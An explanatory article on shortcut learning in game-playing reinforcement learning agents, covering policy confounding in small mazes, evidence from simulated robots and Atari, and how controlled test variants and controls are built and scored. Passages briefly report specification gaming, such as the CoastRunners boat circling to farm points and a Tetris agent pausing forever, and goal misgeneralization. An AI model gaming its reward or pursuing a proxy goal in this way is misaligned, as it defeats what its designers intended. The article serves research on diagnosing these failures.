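# Shortcut learning in game agents and how controlled test variants expose it

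## What a shortcut is and why standard levels hide it

Shortcut learning is a machine learning failure in which a trained system produces the right results by a rule its developers did not intend, and the rule fails when conditions change in a way that should not matter. Researchers have described it in image classifiers, language models and software that reads X-rays. It also affects game agents, which are programs that play video games or act in simulators. Games are a good place to study it because an experimenter can often change one feature, leave the rest alone and have the same agent play again.

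### Agents, policies and training

An agent is a program that receives observations from a game or simulator, called the environment, and chooses actions. Observations can be the pixels on the screen or a list of objects and their positions. Actions can be pressing the jump button or, in a driving simulator, turning the wheel. This exchange repeats in a loop. In each cycle, according to the introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment presents its current state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that measures success. An episode is one play of a level, from its start to success, failure or the time limit.

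The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to turn observations into actions. Some policies use only the current observation. Others have a memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that updates an internal state with each new observation, and whose policy picks the next action from that state. Memory makes more shortcuts possible, because the policy can count steps or store its last moves even when the screen shows neither.

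Developers train such policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many episodes, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of someone else's play. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe as ordinary classification in which the agent learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. Large language models can also play, typically by reading a description of the situation and writing out a move.

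Rewards and recorded demonstrations contain no information about why an action was right. The agent receives a reward when its character touches the coin, whatever feature of the picture led it there. A demonstration pairs an observation with an action but does not identify which part of the observation the demonstrator used. Training therefore constrains what the agent does in the situations it meets, but only indirectly constrains which features it relies on when it acts.

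### The definition of a shortcut

The term became established in machine learning through *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The paper does not present the phenomenon as new. Statisticians and computer scientists already knew it under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture), and animal psychologists call it unintended cue learning. In one of the paper's examples, which came to Geirhos and colleagues by word of mouth, rats learned to find their way through a maze by the smell of its paint. They had seemed to be telling subtle colours apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but they lost the ability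 once the experimenters controlled for odour. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on the networks that grade language models' answers, still uses the 2020 definition.

The same article makes the definition exact with a toy problem in which a network must sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem: go by shape, go by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. Geirhos and colleagues arrange the possible rules in nested sets. The widest set contains every rule, including useless ones. Within it is the set of rules that fit the training pictures, and within that is the set of rules that also work on new pictures from the same source. All three rules belong to this third set. Only some rules in it, including the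 intended one, still work on pictures that differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut is a rule that works on new pictures of the same kind but fails on the systematically different ones. Their plain network learned to go by location, which a convolutional network, the usual design for images, could not have used because of its architecture.

In games, a shortcut is a decision rule that succeeds on standard levels but fails when a feature irrelevant to the intended task changes. Standard levels are the kind the agent trained on, and researchers normally report scores on them. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, though people tend to have firm expectations about it. A game with a clear objective leaves less room for disagreement than most tasks do. A shortcut is not an error on standard levels, and it does not hurt the agent's performance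 if the agent never plays anything else.

### Why equal scores can hide different policies

CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), is a clear example. The character starts at the far left of each level, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles fill the space between. Touching the coin earns the only reward. Imagine one policy that steers towards the coin, wherever it is, and another that steers to the right-hand end of the level and ignores the coin. If both handle obstacles in the same way, they press the same buttons at the same moments on every such level.

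Let *h* be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode, and let π₁(*h*) and π₂(*h*) be the actions that two policies choose after it. Suppose π₁(*h*) = π₂(*h*) for every history that can arise on standard levels. Both policies start from the same opening observations, so they take the same first action. Even if the game involves chance, the same action in the same situation gives the same odds for what comes next. The two policies therefore reach each possible second step with equal probability, choose the same action there, and continue this way to the end of the episode. Every possible episode is exactly as likely under one policy as under the other, so their average scores are equal, as is any other quantity computed from watching them play. Running more episodes on standard levels would not distinguish them. The policies may still disagree completely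 on histories that standard levels never produce, such as one in which the coin lies behind the character.

Gross and colleagues make the same point using Markov chains. Under a fixed policy, the game becomes a chain of states with a definite probability for each transition. They call two policies that yield the same chain "observationally indistinguishable", but such policies can still differ internally. One might weight the fuel gauge most heavily and the other the map coordinates, while both always choose the same actions. Saying that two policies act for different reasons means only that their actions depend on different features of the input, and doesn't imply that either policy deliberates.

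Real agents seldom match move for move, but the problem arises even if only their scores are close. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. The model it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The paper distinguishes this from a worse case, in which a spurious feature carries extra information during training, so a model that uses it scores higher than one following the intended rule. Its example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. When the agent with the best score is chosen, chance determines whether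 it uses a shortcut in the underspecified case, but the choice favours the shortcut when the spurious feature carries extra information.

Testing on more standard levels does not help either, because a generator that always puts the coin at the far right will put it there on the ten-thousandth level too. Researchers also look inside the network by computing importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an action. But Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that these maps show that an object matters without showing how the policy uses it. They conclude that one has to alter the game. That may be too strong as a claim about all future inspection methods, but the argument about histories does establish the narrower claim that evidence from play has to come from situations that standard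 levels leave out.

### Failures that resemble shortcuts

An agent that cannot clear a wide pit scores badly on standard levels too, and its lack of skill is enough to explain the score. Only on altered levels can lack of skill be mistaken for a shortcut. If the enemies move faster, a policy that uses all the right information may still lose because its timing was only good enough for slow ones. Blüml and colleagues therefore test Atari agents mainly on simplifications, variants where people who know the original game do as well or better, and report large falls in the agents' scores on them.

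Memorising individual levels is a separate problem, which reinforcement learning researchers usually call overfitting. The standard check is to test agents on levels they were not trained on. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) generated mazes from numbered seeds, trained agents on one set of seeds and tested them on another. An agent that had only stored the solutions to its training mazes would fail in the new ones. Cobbe and colleagues applied the same check to CoinRun. The check detects memorisation but does not detect the shortcut described above, because a policy of running right works just as well on new levels. Memorisation and shortcuts are harder to separate in a game with only one level, where there are no new levels to test on. A stored list of moves succeeds on the standard level but may fail after a delay that has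 nothing to do with the task, so it is a shortcut by the definition given earlier.

An agent can also go wrong because the scoring is faulty. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress round the course. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it outscored any boat that finished the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define such behaviour as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They loosely call it finding a shortcut to reward, and Geirhos and colleagues likewise count as a shortcut an algorithm that paused Tetris for ever to avoid losing. It is better to keep the two problems apart,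 because they show up in different places. Anyone who watches the boat for a minute on the ordinary course can see that something is wrong, whereas an agent with a shortcut looks faultless there, and its reward may be exactly the one the designers wanted. The boat needs a better scoring rule, while the other agent needs different training experience or a different network. A single agent can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes of faulty objectives and wrongly learned goals.

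The hardest failure to define is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test. It compares two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ, the record of its states and actions on the altered level. The probability of τ is *p*_agt(τ) if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards, and *p*_dev(τ) if it came from a "device", a policy with no particular aim, averaged over possible policies. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the true reward is low and *p*_agt(τ) exceeds *p*_dev(τ) on average. In other words, the agent does badly at its task, but its behaviour is better explained as pursuing some goal than as aimless activity.

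Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. They define a goal as a task that the behaviour can be viewed as solving, so the network does not need to contain a represented goal or any desire.

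Much goal misgeneralization is also shortcut learning. The CoinRun policy that runs right has learned a shortcut, because it fails when the coin moves even though the task is still to reach the coin. If it also jumps over every pit on its way to an empty wall, it is a case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues note the resemblance to image classifiers that rely on unreliable features, and they list among the preconditions a proxy that tracks the true reward in training but diverges from it later. Some authors equate the two terms, including Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), who write in *HackAtari* that shortcut learning is called goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning.

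A policy can rely on a shortcut without pursuing a wrong goal. For example, a policy might jump on the fortieth step because the pit has always arrived then. If the pit moves, the character falls in. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) would class this as capability misgeneralization, its term for incompetent behaviour under new conditions. "Shortcut" refers to what the policy depends on, while "capability misgeneralization" and "goal misgeneralization" describe how it behaves when it fails. The kind of failure matters in practice because an agent that falls into a pit does limited damage, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage as it becomes more skilled.

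Some cases of goal misgeneralization fit the word "shortcut" only awkwardly. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, the agent earns reward for collecting apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are nearly always present early in an episode, so over short training episodes an agent that always prefers shields earns about as much as one that prefers them only while there are monsters. A policy that learned the simpler preference has left out a condition it didn't need during training, rather than followed a misleading object.

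### What a game agent can come to rely on

Researchers have found a few kinds of shortcut in game agents, which can occur together. A policy may rely on time, acting when an event has always happened instead of responding to the event. It may rely on order, repeating a sequence of moves or subgoals that was the same in every training episode. Or it may follow a proxy cue, such as a colour, a place or another object on the screen, that accompanies what matters during training. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes Pong agents that place their paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

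The remaining family of shortcuts relies on the agent's own past actions. An imitator may learn to repeat its last action because the demonstrator usually did, and an agent that always takes the same route may use its own position or posture to infer what it should be checking in the game. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, argue that timers, postures and earlier action sequences can stand in for the true state of the game as long as the agent keeps to its usual path. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes the imitator, which inherits its misleading correlation from the recordings, from the agent on a fixed route, which helps create the correlation by the way it plays.

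## How repeated play produces shortcuts

In CoinRun, the level generator placed every coin at the right-hand end, so the misleading correlation existed before any agent had played. Suau and colleagues study policy confounding, in which correlations arise only because of how the agent plays. Early in training, an agent tries many actions and encounters many situations, but later it settles on one way of playing and keeps meeting the same few. Two observations that the game's rules don't connect may always occur together in those situations, and the network can learn to use one in place of the other.

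### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small grid world with a start on the left and two goals on the right, one green and one purple. A green or purple signal, visible only in the starting cell, indicates the correct goal. Reaching that goal earns 1 point and reaching the other loses 1. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so shorter routes score better. The agent can always see its location, and its network receives the last ten observations together, which gives it a memory of the signal.

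At first the agent needs that memory. If it wanders at random, it may reach any part of the maze after either signal, so its location does not indicate the correct goal. Training then teaches it to head directly for the goal, taking the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Because the agent is now on the upper path only when the signal was green, its location carries the same information as the signal, and a policy that ignores the signal after the first move performs just as well. This works only if the two routes stay separate. Other routes are just as short, and an agent that used the same corridor for both colours would still need to remember the signal when it reached the end.

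Suau and colleagues tested for the shortcut by training agents in the ordinary maze and then running them in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice pushes an agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. An agent that saw a green signal ends up on the lower path, where the purple goal has been correct for a long stretch of training. If its policy uses location alone, it goes to the purple goal and loses a point. Such a policy does worse than guessing, because the ice always moves the agent to the side with the wrong goal. Averaged over ten runs, the agents scored clearly lower on the ice than in the ordinary maze.

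A lower score could have another cause, so they also examined what the network's choices depended on. At each cell of the maze, they gave it the same ten observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the colour switched, and measured the difference between the two sets of action probabilities using the KL divergence. Before training, switching the colour made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference in the top right cell, close to the goals. By 30,000 steps that difference had shrunk, and by 100,000 it had gone, while the difference in the starting cell had grown. The trained agent still used the signal, but only to choose its first move. This is stronger evidence than the fall in score because it comes from the network's response to a single changed input and does not depend on the ice.

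### Familiar places reached by an unfamiliar route

Every position the agent reaches by slipping on the ice was already possible in the ordinary maze. An agent that went up and then changed course could have reached the lower path with a green signal in memory. Suau and colleagues therefore call the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalization, which means doing the task in situations that the training environment allows but the agent's usual route avoids. They treat it as a special case of out-of-distribution generalization, which means coping with any conditions that differ from training.

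They illustrate the difference with an office robot that fetches coffee by one corridor and makes copies in a printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room but comes back with a photocopy, because it had only ever been in that room when someone wanted copies. Asking the same robot to cross a wet floor or fetch a glass of water would be a test of the wider kind, since it has never done either. They concede that blocking the corridor also changes the environment, but argue that this only forces the robot to take a different path, one it could have taken all along.

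The effect does not require memory. In their Diversion maze, the agent's current observation contains everything it needs. The maze has two rows and seven columns, and the observation is eight binary numbers, seven for the column and one for the row. The best route runs along the top row from start to goal. Once the agent follows this route every time, the row number never changes, and the network can ignore it.

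The altered maze has a diversion sign that forces the agent into the bottom row. The agent needs the row number there because the same column can require a different move. A network that ignores the number responds as if the agent were still in the top row. In the T-Maze, the agent replaced one piece of information with another, whereas here it stopped using the row number, which had become constant. The agent could see the number in both rows, so a better view or a longer memory would not have helped.

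### The formal definition

The mathematics distinguishes what an agent needs to know in general from what it needs to know while it follows its usual policy. Let *s* be the full state, which in the T-Maze is the whole history of locations, signals and moves. A state representation Φ keeps some of the variables in *s* and discards the rest. For example, Φ(*s*) could be the current location alone.

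A representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict what happens next, in every possible state and for every action *a*. For rewards, this means

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(Φ(*s*), *a*),

where the right-hand side is the reward in any state that shares the kept values. A matching condition requires the kept variables to give the correct odds for their own next values. In the T-Maze, the initial signal and the current location together satisfy both conditions. Neither is enough alone, so the pair is also minimal, meaning that no variable can be dropped.

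A representation is π-Markov if it meets the same conditions in the states that a policy π visits, for the actions π takes there. Its predictions may be wrong everywhere else. A π-Markov representation never requires more variables than the minimal Markov representation, and sometimes it requires fewer. In the extreme case, a policy that always stands still gets the same reward in the same place at every step, so its π-Markov representation needs no variables. For the trained T-Maze agent, location alone is enough from the first move onwards.

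Policy confounding is the gap between these two standards, and the definition uses the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for setting a variable by intervention instead of observing the value it happens to take. Let *R*^π(Φ(*s*), *a*) be the reward when policy π has brought the agent to a state with the kept values. Let *R*^π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*) be the reward when an experimenter sets those values directly, allowing for every state that shares them, including states π never visits. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

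*R*^π(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ *R*^π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*),

or if the same kind of mismatch appears in the odds for the next step.

Suppose that the agent in the T-Maze is at the green goal at step 8, ignoring the cost of each step. Under the trained policy, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so the probability that the signal was green is 1 and the reward is +1. If an experimenter instead places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 if the signal was green and −1 if it was purple. When the two signals are equally likely, the average reward is ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0. Location therefore predicts the reward perfectly under the trained policy, but does not predict it at all when the experimenter chooses the location.

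Suau and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Whenever a policy lets a representation drop a variable that the minimal Markov representation needs, the policy confounds the smaller representation. Otherwise, the smaller representation would predict correctly in unvisited states too, which would make it Markov. The minimal representation would then contain an unnecessary variable, contradicting the assumption that it is minimal.

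The theorem establishes what a network can ignore on its usual route, but experiments show that training does not always lead the network to ignore it. In *Breaking Habits*, agents that learned from raw estimates of future reward settled on the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, and their policies largely stopped depending on the signal after the start. Agents that learned from the advantage (how much better an action is than the average) kept using the signal throughout the maze and continued to vary their routes, which the maze does not penalize.

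### Why learning from current behaviour makes it worse

Training algorithms differ in how much old experience they use. An on-policy method, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), learns only from episodes that the current policy has just played. In these experiments, PPO collected 128 steps at a time and went over them three times before collecting more. An off-policy method can also learn from what earlier policies did. DQN (the deep Q-network) estimates the future reward of each action and draws its training examples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that held 100,000 steps here.

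Suau and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on the T-Maze, Diversion and a third maze in which the agent must collect a key before opening a door. They paused training at intervals to score the agents on the original and changed versions of each maze, and averaged the results over ten training seeds. DQN played optimally on both versions of all three mazes, even long after it had settled on a route. PPO's scores on the two versions rose together at first, but as the agents committed to a route, their scores on the changed mazes began to fall while they still did well on the originals.

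PPO agents learned to handle the changed maze, then lost that ability through further training on a task they had already mastered. Their score on the changed maze rose before it fell, so the later low score can't be explained by their never having had the skill. The loss was not visible in the training score, and a single test at the end would not have shown that the agents once had the ability.

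While the policy is still changing, batches of experience include green signals on the lower path and purple signals on the upper one, so a network that ignored the signal would incur a large penalty. Once the agent commits to its two routes, those cases disappear and the network is no longer penalised for ignoring the signal. Ignoring it also doesn't change the agent's route, so the next batch looks the same. Because a neural network uses the same weights for all states, thousands of updates on this narrow set of examples can overwrite what it learned from a wider one. A lookup table with a separate entry for every state would keep its old entries.

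Suau and colleagues also ran DQN with a buffer that held only the last 10,000 steps, and its score on the iced maze fell too. DQN's random exploration stopped after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer held none of that experience by step 30,000, while the large one still held all of it at step 100,000. This test supports the explanation better than the comparison with PPO does, since DQN and PPO differ in many other ways. For example, *Breaking Habits* suggests that most versions of PPO cancel the protection that advantages would otherwise give, because they rescale the advantages in each batch. The buffer result also implies that off-policy learning helps prevent shortcuts only while the stored experience remains varied.

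### Evidence from larger games and simulators

Suau and colleagues built their mazes as teaching examples and say that their paper does not cover the extent of policy confounding in more realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* used the same three mazes two years later and also drew no conclusion about complex environments. The evidence from larger environments is less direct and comes from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

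In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained ten agents with each of several algorithms to move simulated robots without falling. They then had each agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. The robot and its physics stayed the same, and the other agent could almost always continue from that point. The table gives the share of attempts that failed, usually in a fall, first when agents continued from their own states and then when they took over from agents trained with the same algorithm. SAC and TD3 are both off-policy methods.

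| Simulated robot | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% → 81.6% | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% → 70.1% | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% → 56.5% | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% |
| Ant | 1.0% → 3.5% | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% |

On the first three robots, the on-policy method did worst, as expected from the argument about narrow experience, but the off-policy methods also failed often. The four-legged Ant, which is hard to tip over, was affected little. Lan and colleagues observed that each Humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that took over had to move from another agent's posture to its own without falling.

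Suau and colleagues read these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, in which agents come to rely on features of their habitual posture. This reading may be correct, but the experiment doesn't establish it. When Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six Humanoid agents passed through, they found almost no overlap between agents. The test agent may therefore have failed because it had never learned to recover from unfamiliar postures, without any misleading correlation being involved. In the T-Maze experiment, the researchers could distinguish between these explanations because they knew which variable the agent ought to use and could switch it, but nobody has identified the equivalent variables for a humanoid's posture.

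An older experiment on a full game is similarly ambiguous. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They trained a version of DQN with a replay buffer, always from the same opening position. When they filled in one line segment before play began, which leaves the agent slightly nearer to finishing, its reward fell to about a tenth. They also tested positions that can arise in normal play, by having the agent take over a game begun by a human or another agent, or take ten or twenty random moves partway through its own. Episodes ended sooner, and the agent misjudged its prospects more, in positions that normal play can never produce than in these reachable ones. Much of the brittleness was therefore not a failure of out-of-trajectory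 generalization in the strict sense, which covers only reachable positions.

Two details of the Amidar results do fit the repeated-play account. Agents that Witty and colleagues stopped training early coped only minimally better with changed positions than fully trained ones, which resembles PPO's decline on the iced maze. Starting every training episode with 50 random moves helped most, nearly doubling the reward from both human and impossible starting positions.

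*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) isolates a related effect more cleanly. An agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross, each with its own background colour, and has to reach the centre. It could also move between ends, and would then see every colour at every end, but the best policy goes straight to the centre. On those direct routes, the colour perfectly predicts the correct move. Across 100 seeds, PPO agents learned all four cases but failed on a new background colour. Agents that began each training episode by exploring saw the other combinations of colour and position, and did far better on the new colour.

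Weltevrede and colleagues describe policy confounding as complementary to their own account. In their test, unlike in the iced maze, a new colour could never appear in training, however the agent moved. The test shows that a narrow set of routes can harm an agent on levels that look different, as well as on detours through familiar levels. The same exploratory openings also improved test scores in a first-person maze in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game *Doom*, when the goal and the agent were placed in new positions. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the method improved results in some games but not others in Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels. Correlations that come from the agent's own routes may matter a good deal in some games and hardly at all in others. However, the method also discards experience that the agent could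 have learned from, which could hide a benefit.

Repeated play can also limit an agent that plans ahead. MuZero, a system from DeepMind, learns a model of the game and uses it to simulate possible moves before choosing one. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control tasks, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The further a policy departed from the ones that gathered the training data, the less accurately the model predicted its rewards. MuZero's search favours moves to which its policy already assigns high probability. This keeps the search mostly where the model is accurate, but it also limits how much planning can improve the policy. As with the robots, missing experience alone could explain the errors, without any confounding.

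Blüml and colleagues found in 2025 that agents consistently rely on shortcuts in full-size Atari games. However, we cannot tell from a fall in score on an altered game whether the game's design or the agent's routine created the correlation behind a shortcut. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to repeat measurements like those in the T-Maze during training and check whether a policy stops using a necessary variable as its routes narrow.

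## How a controlled test variant is built and scored

Suau and colleagues knew which information mattered in the mazes they had built, but in most games the experimenter has to guess what an agent relies on and then build a level to test that guess. A controlled test variant is a copy of a standard level in which the experimenter changes only the suspected cue, keeping the level solvable and no harder than before. A second variant, the control, should be equally unfamiliar to the agent but leave the cue valid. The agent then plays both without further training, and the experimenter compares the results.

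### An invented level with three shortcuts

This example level is invented. The character starts midway between a red lever and a blue one. A sign shows the colour of the lever to pull first, and pulling the other one first ends the episode in failure. A gate past the levers is open only during steps 40 to 49, and walking into it while it is closed also ends the episode. Two exits are beyond the gate, and the correct one has a star on its door. The star is on the left in some levels and the right in others. In every training level, the sign was red and a lamp stood beside the correct exit. Pulling both levers and walking to the gate takes about 30 steps, and the time limit is 100.

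Consider four hypothetical policies for this level. The gate-watcher follows the sign, goes through the gate on seeing it open, and chooses the starred door. The other three each differ from the gate-watcher in one way. The step-counter walks through at step 40 whether or not the gate is open, the order-repeater always pulls the red lever first, and the lamp-follower takes the exit beside the lamp.

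| Policy | Standard level | Gate open at steps 45–54 | Sign shows blue | Lamp beside the wrong exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-watcher | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Step-counter | succeeds | **fails** | succeeds | succeeds |
| Order-repeater | succeeds | succeeds | **fails** | succeeds |
| Lamp-follower | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | **fails** |

Each variant singles out one shortcut, which the standard level can't do because it doesn't distinguish the four policies. A variant with a late gate, a blue sign and a misplaced lamp would defeat all three shortcuts, so a failure on it would not identify the cause. Real agents can combine shortcuts, and one that counts steps and follows the lamp would fail two variants.

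Moving the lamp to the wrong exit is a better test than removing it, because the lamp and the star then point to different exits and the agent has to choose between them. If the lamp were removed, an agent that normally follows it might follow the star instead and pass.

### Choosing what to change

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) divides the features of a test level into relevant ones, which should affect how hard it is, and irrelevant ones, which should not. The division depends on the task. A self-driving car, for example, should respond to the colour of a traffic light but not to the colour of an obstacle. The blue sign in the invented level differs slightly, because it changes the correct action without making the level harder.

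Burnell and colleagues applied the scheme to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents face tasks modelled on animal cognition tests. They studied 68 agents on 99 simple tasks of fetching a reward, and labelled each task by the reward's size, distance, colour and position. Across all the agents, the correlation between success and whether the reward was on the left or the right was only 0.02. But one agent, Sparklemotion, was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left and poor at reaching those on its right. An average over many agents can hide a dependence like this, so each agent should be tested separately.

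Building variants is better than sorting existing levels because an experimenter can vary one feature while keeping another fixed. In the same data from the competition's tasks, the reward's distance and whether it lay behind the agent had a correlation of 0.66, so an agent that did badly on distant rewards might have struggled with the distance or with the need to turn round. Small details of the layout matter too. For example, the invented character starts midway between the levers so that reversing their order doesn't change when the character reaches the gate.

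Experimenters can check that a variant is no harder than the original by having people play both, as Blüml and colleagues did, or by training new agents on the variant. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on their altered games, and the agents learned most of them. The two exceptions were *Donkey Kong* without barrels and *Kangaroo* without its monkeys and falling coconuts, where the agents still scored zero, although people scored far more on these versions than on the originals. If an agent trained on the original game also scores zero on one of these variants, a shortcut is not the only explanation, because the training method fails there even with practice.

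### Building the control

An agent may do badly on a variant simply because something about it is new, and the control measures this effect. In the control for the invented level, the gate can open five steps early, from step 35 to step 44, instead of five steps late. Both changes shift the opening by the same amount and leave it ten steps long. A step-counter that walks through at step 40 succeeds with the early gate and fails with the late one, while a gate-watcher succeeds with both.

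This works only if the experimenter first records, on standard levels, the step at which the agent usually goes through the gate. An agent that usually goes through at step 46 would show the opposite pattern, failing with the early gate and passing with the late one.

The other two cues need different controls. For the sign, the control can move the red patch to another wall. For the lamp, it can put the lamp on the far side of the correct door, where it has never stood. There is no standard measure for telling whether two changes are equally unfamiliar to a network, so choosing a control requires judgement. Using two different controls makes the result less likely to depend on a poor choice.

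### Comparing the two results

Researchers test the agents zero-shot, without any training on the variant. Such training would let a step-counter learn the new opening time, which would hide its reliance on counting steps. Other settings should match those used in training. For example, Blüml and colleagues kept sticky actions at 25% in both training and testing. With this setting, the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the one it just chose.

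Suppose that ten agents, each trained from a different seed, play 100 standard levels, 100 with the late gate and 100 with the early gate. The late and early sets are identical apart from the gate. In these invented results, the agents succeed on 95% of standard levels, 92% of control levels and 40% of variant levels. For each agent, subtract its success rate on the control from its rate on the variant. The ten differences, in percentage points, are

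−60, −48, −71, −35, −52, −66, −41, −58, −30, −59.

Their mean is −52 and their standard deviation is 13.4. The standard error of the mean is 13.4/√10 ≈ 4.24. For ten values, Student's *t*-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26, so the 95% confidence interval is

−52 ± 2.26 × 4.24 ≈ −52 ± 9.6,

or about −62 to −42 points. A comparison with the standard level alone would have given a fall of 55 points, 3 of which also appear in the control.

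The calculation uses ten values rather than 1,000 episodes because all the episodes of one agent depend on what that agent happened to learn. Treating every episode as independent would make the interval too narrow. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) likewise uses the training seed rather than the test map as the unit when comparing agents with and without memory.

An interval that excludes zero is good evidence that the agents depend on when the gate opens, but the late gate also requires a longer wait, and the agents might never have learned to stand still for that long. To rule this out, the experimenter could lengthen the corridor before the gate by five steps, so that the wait is the same as in training. An interval that includes zero doesn't rule out that dependence if it is wide enough to include a large fall in performance.

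### Three ways to make variants

Most research on Atari games uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original game programs. Their source code is closed, so HackAtari changes the games by overwriting the emulated console's memory while they run. Earlier researchers had worked out which memory cells hold the position, colour and visibility of many objects. In *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Another group of cells controls the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in columns.

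Finding the right cell can take some care. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both contain the position of the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found that changing cell 21 moves the paddle, while changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. HackAtari can make edits at every step or only when an episode starts, and it can replace the reward.

Memory editing can change only what the game keeps in memory. HackAtari can remove the monkeys from *Kangaroo*, but it cannot move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the program. In the invented level, memory editing could hold the gate shut until step 45 if the gate's state were in memory, but it could not move the levers if their positions were fixed in the program.

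*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by rebuilding 45 of the games in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code to run on graphics processors. An experimenter can change a game at two points. Internal modifications take effect before the software compiles the game, and can replace rules, speeds, images or the way objects appear. Post-step modifications alter the game's state after each step, for example by moving an object, hiding a variable or ending the episode.

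An experimenter can remove the monkeys from *Kangaroo* in two ways. An internal modification replaces the function that controls them with one that does nothing, so they never act. A post-step modification lets the game run normally and erases the monkeys after every step. The second method is easier when the experimenter doesn't want to rewrite the rules, but it can't prevent anything the monkeys do during a step because it runs only afterward.

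When variants are easy to edit, it is also easy to change too much at once. One example in *JAXtari* replaces the coconuts in *Kangaroo* with fireballs and also changes their width and height. If an agent that used to dodge coconuts is hit by a fireball, it may have failed because of the new picture or because the larger object is harder to avoid. A controlled test would need two variants, one that changes only the picture and one that changes only the size.

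JAXtari games closely imitate the originals, but timing, collisions and rare situations may differ slightly. Agents trained on one system do not transfer directly to the other, so a result from JAXtari applies to agents trained in JAXtari. The collection also lacks some of the 57 commonly used games, and several of those it includes have no modifications yet. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change a game's difficulty or objective, and recommend reporting these separately from purely visual changes. For instance, a penalty for shooting enemies creates a new task, so a low score on it is not evidence of a shortcut.

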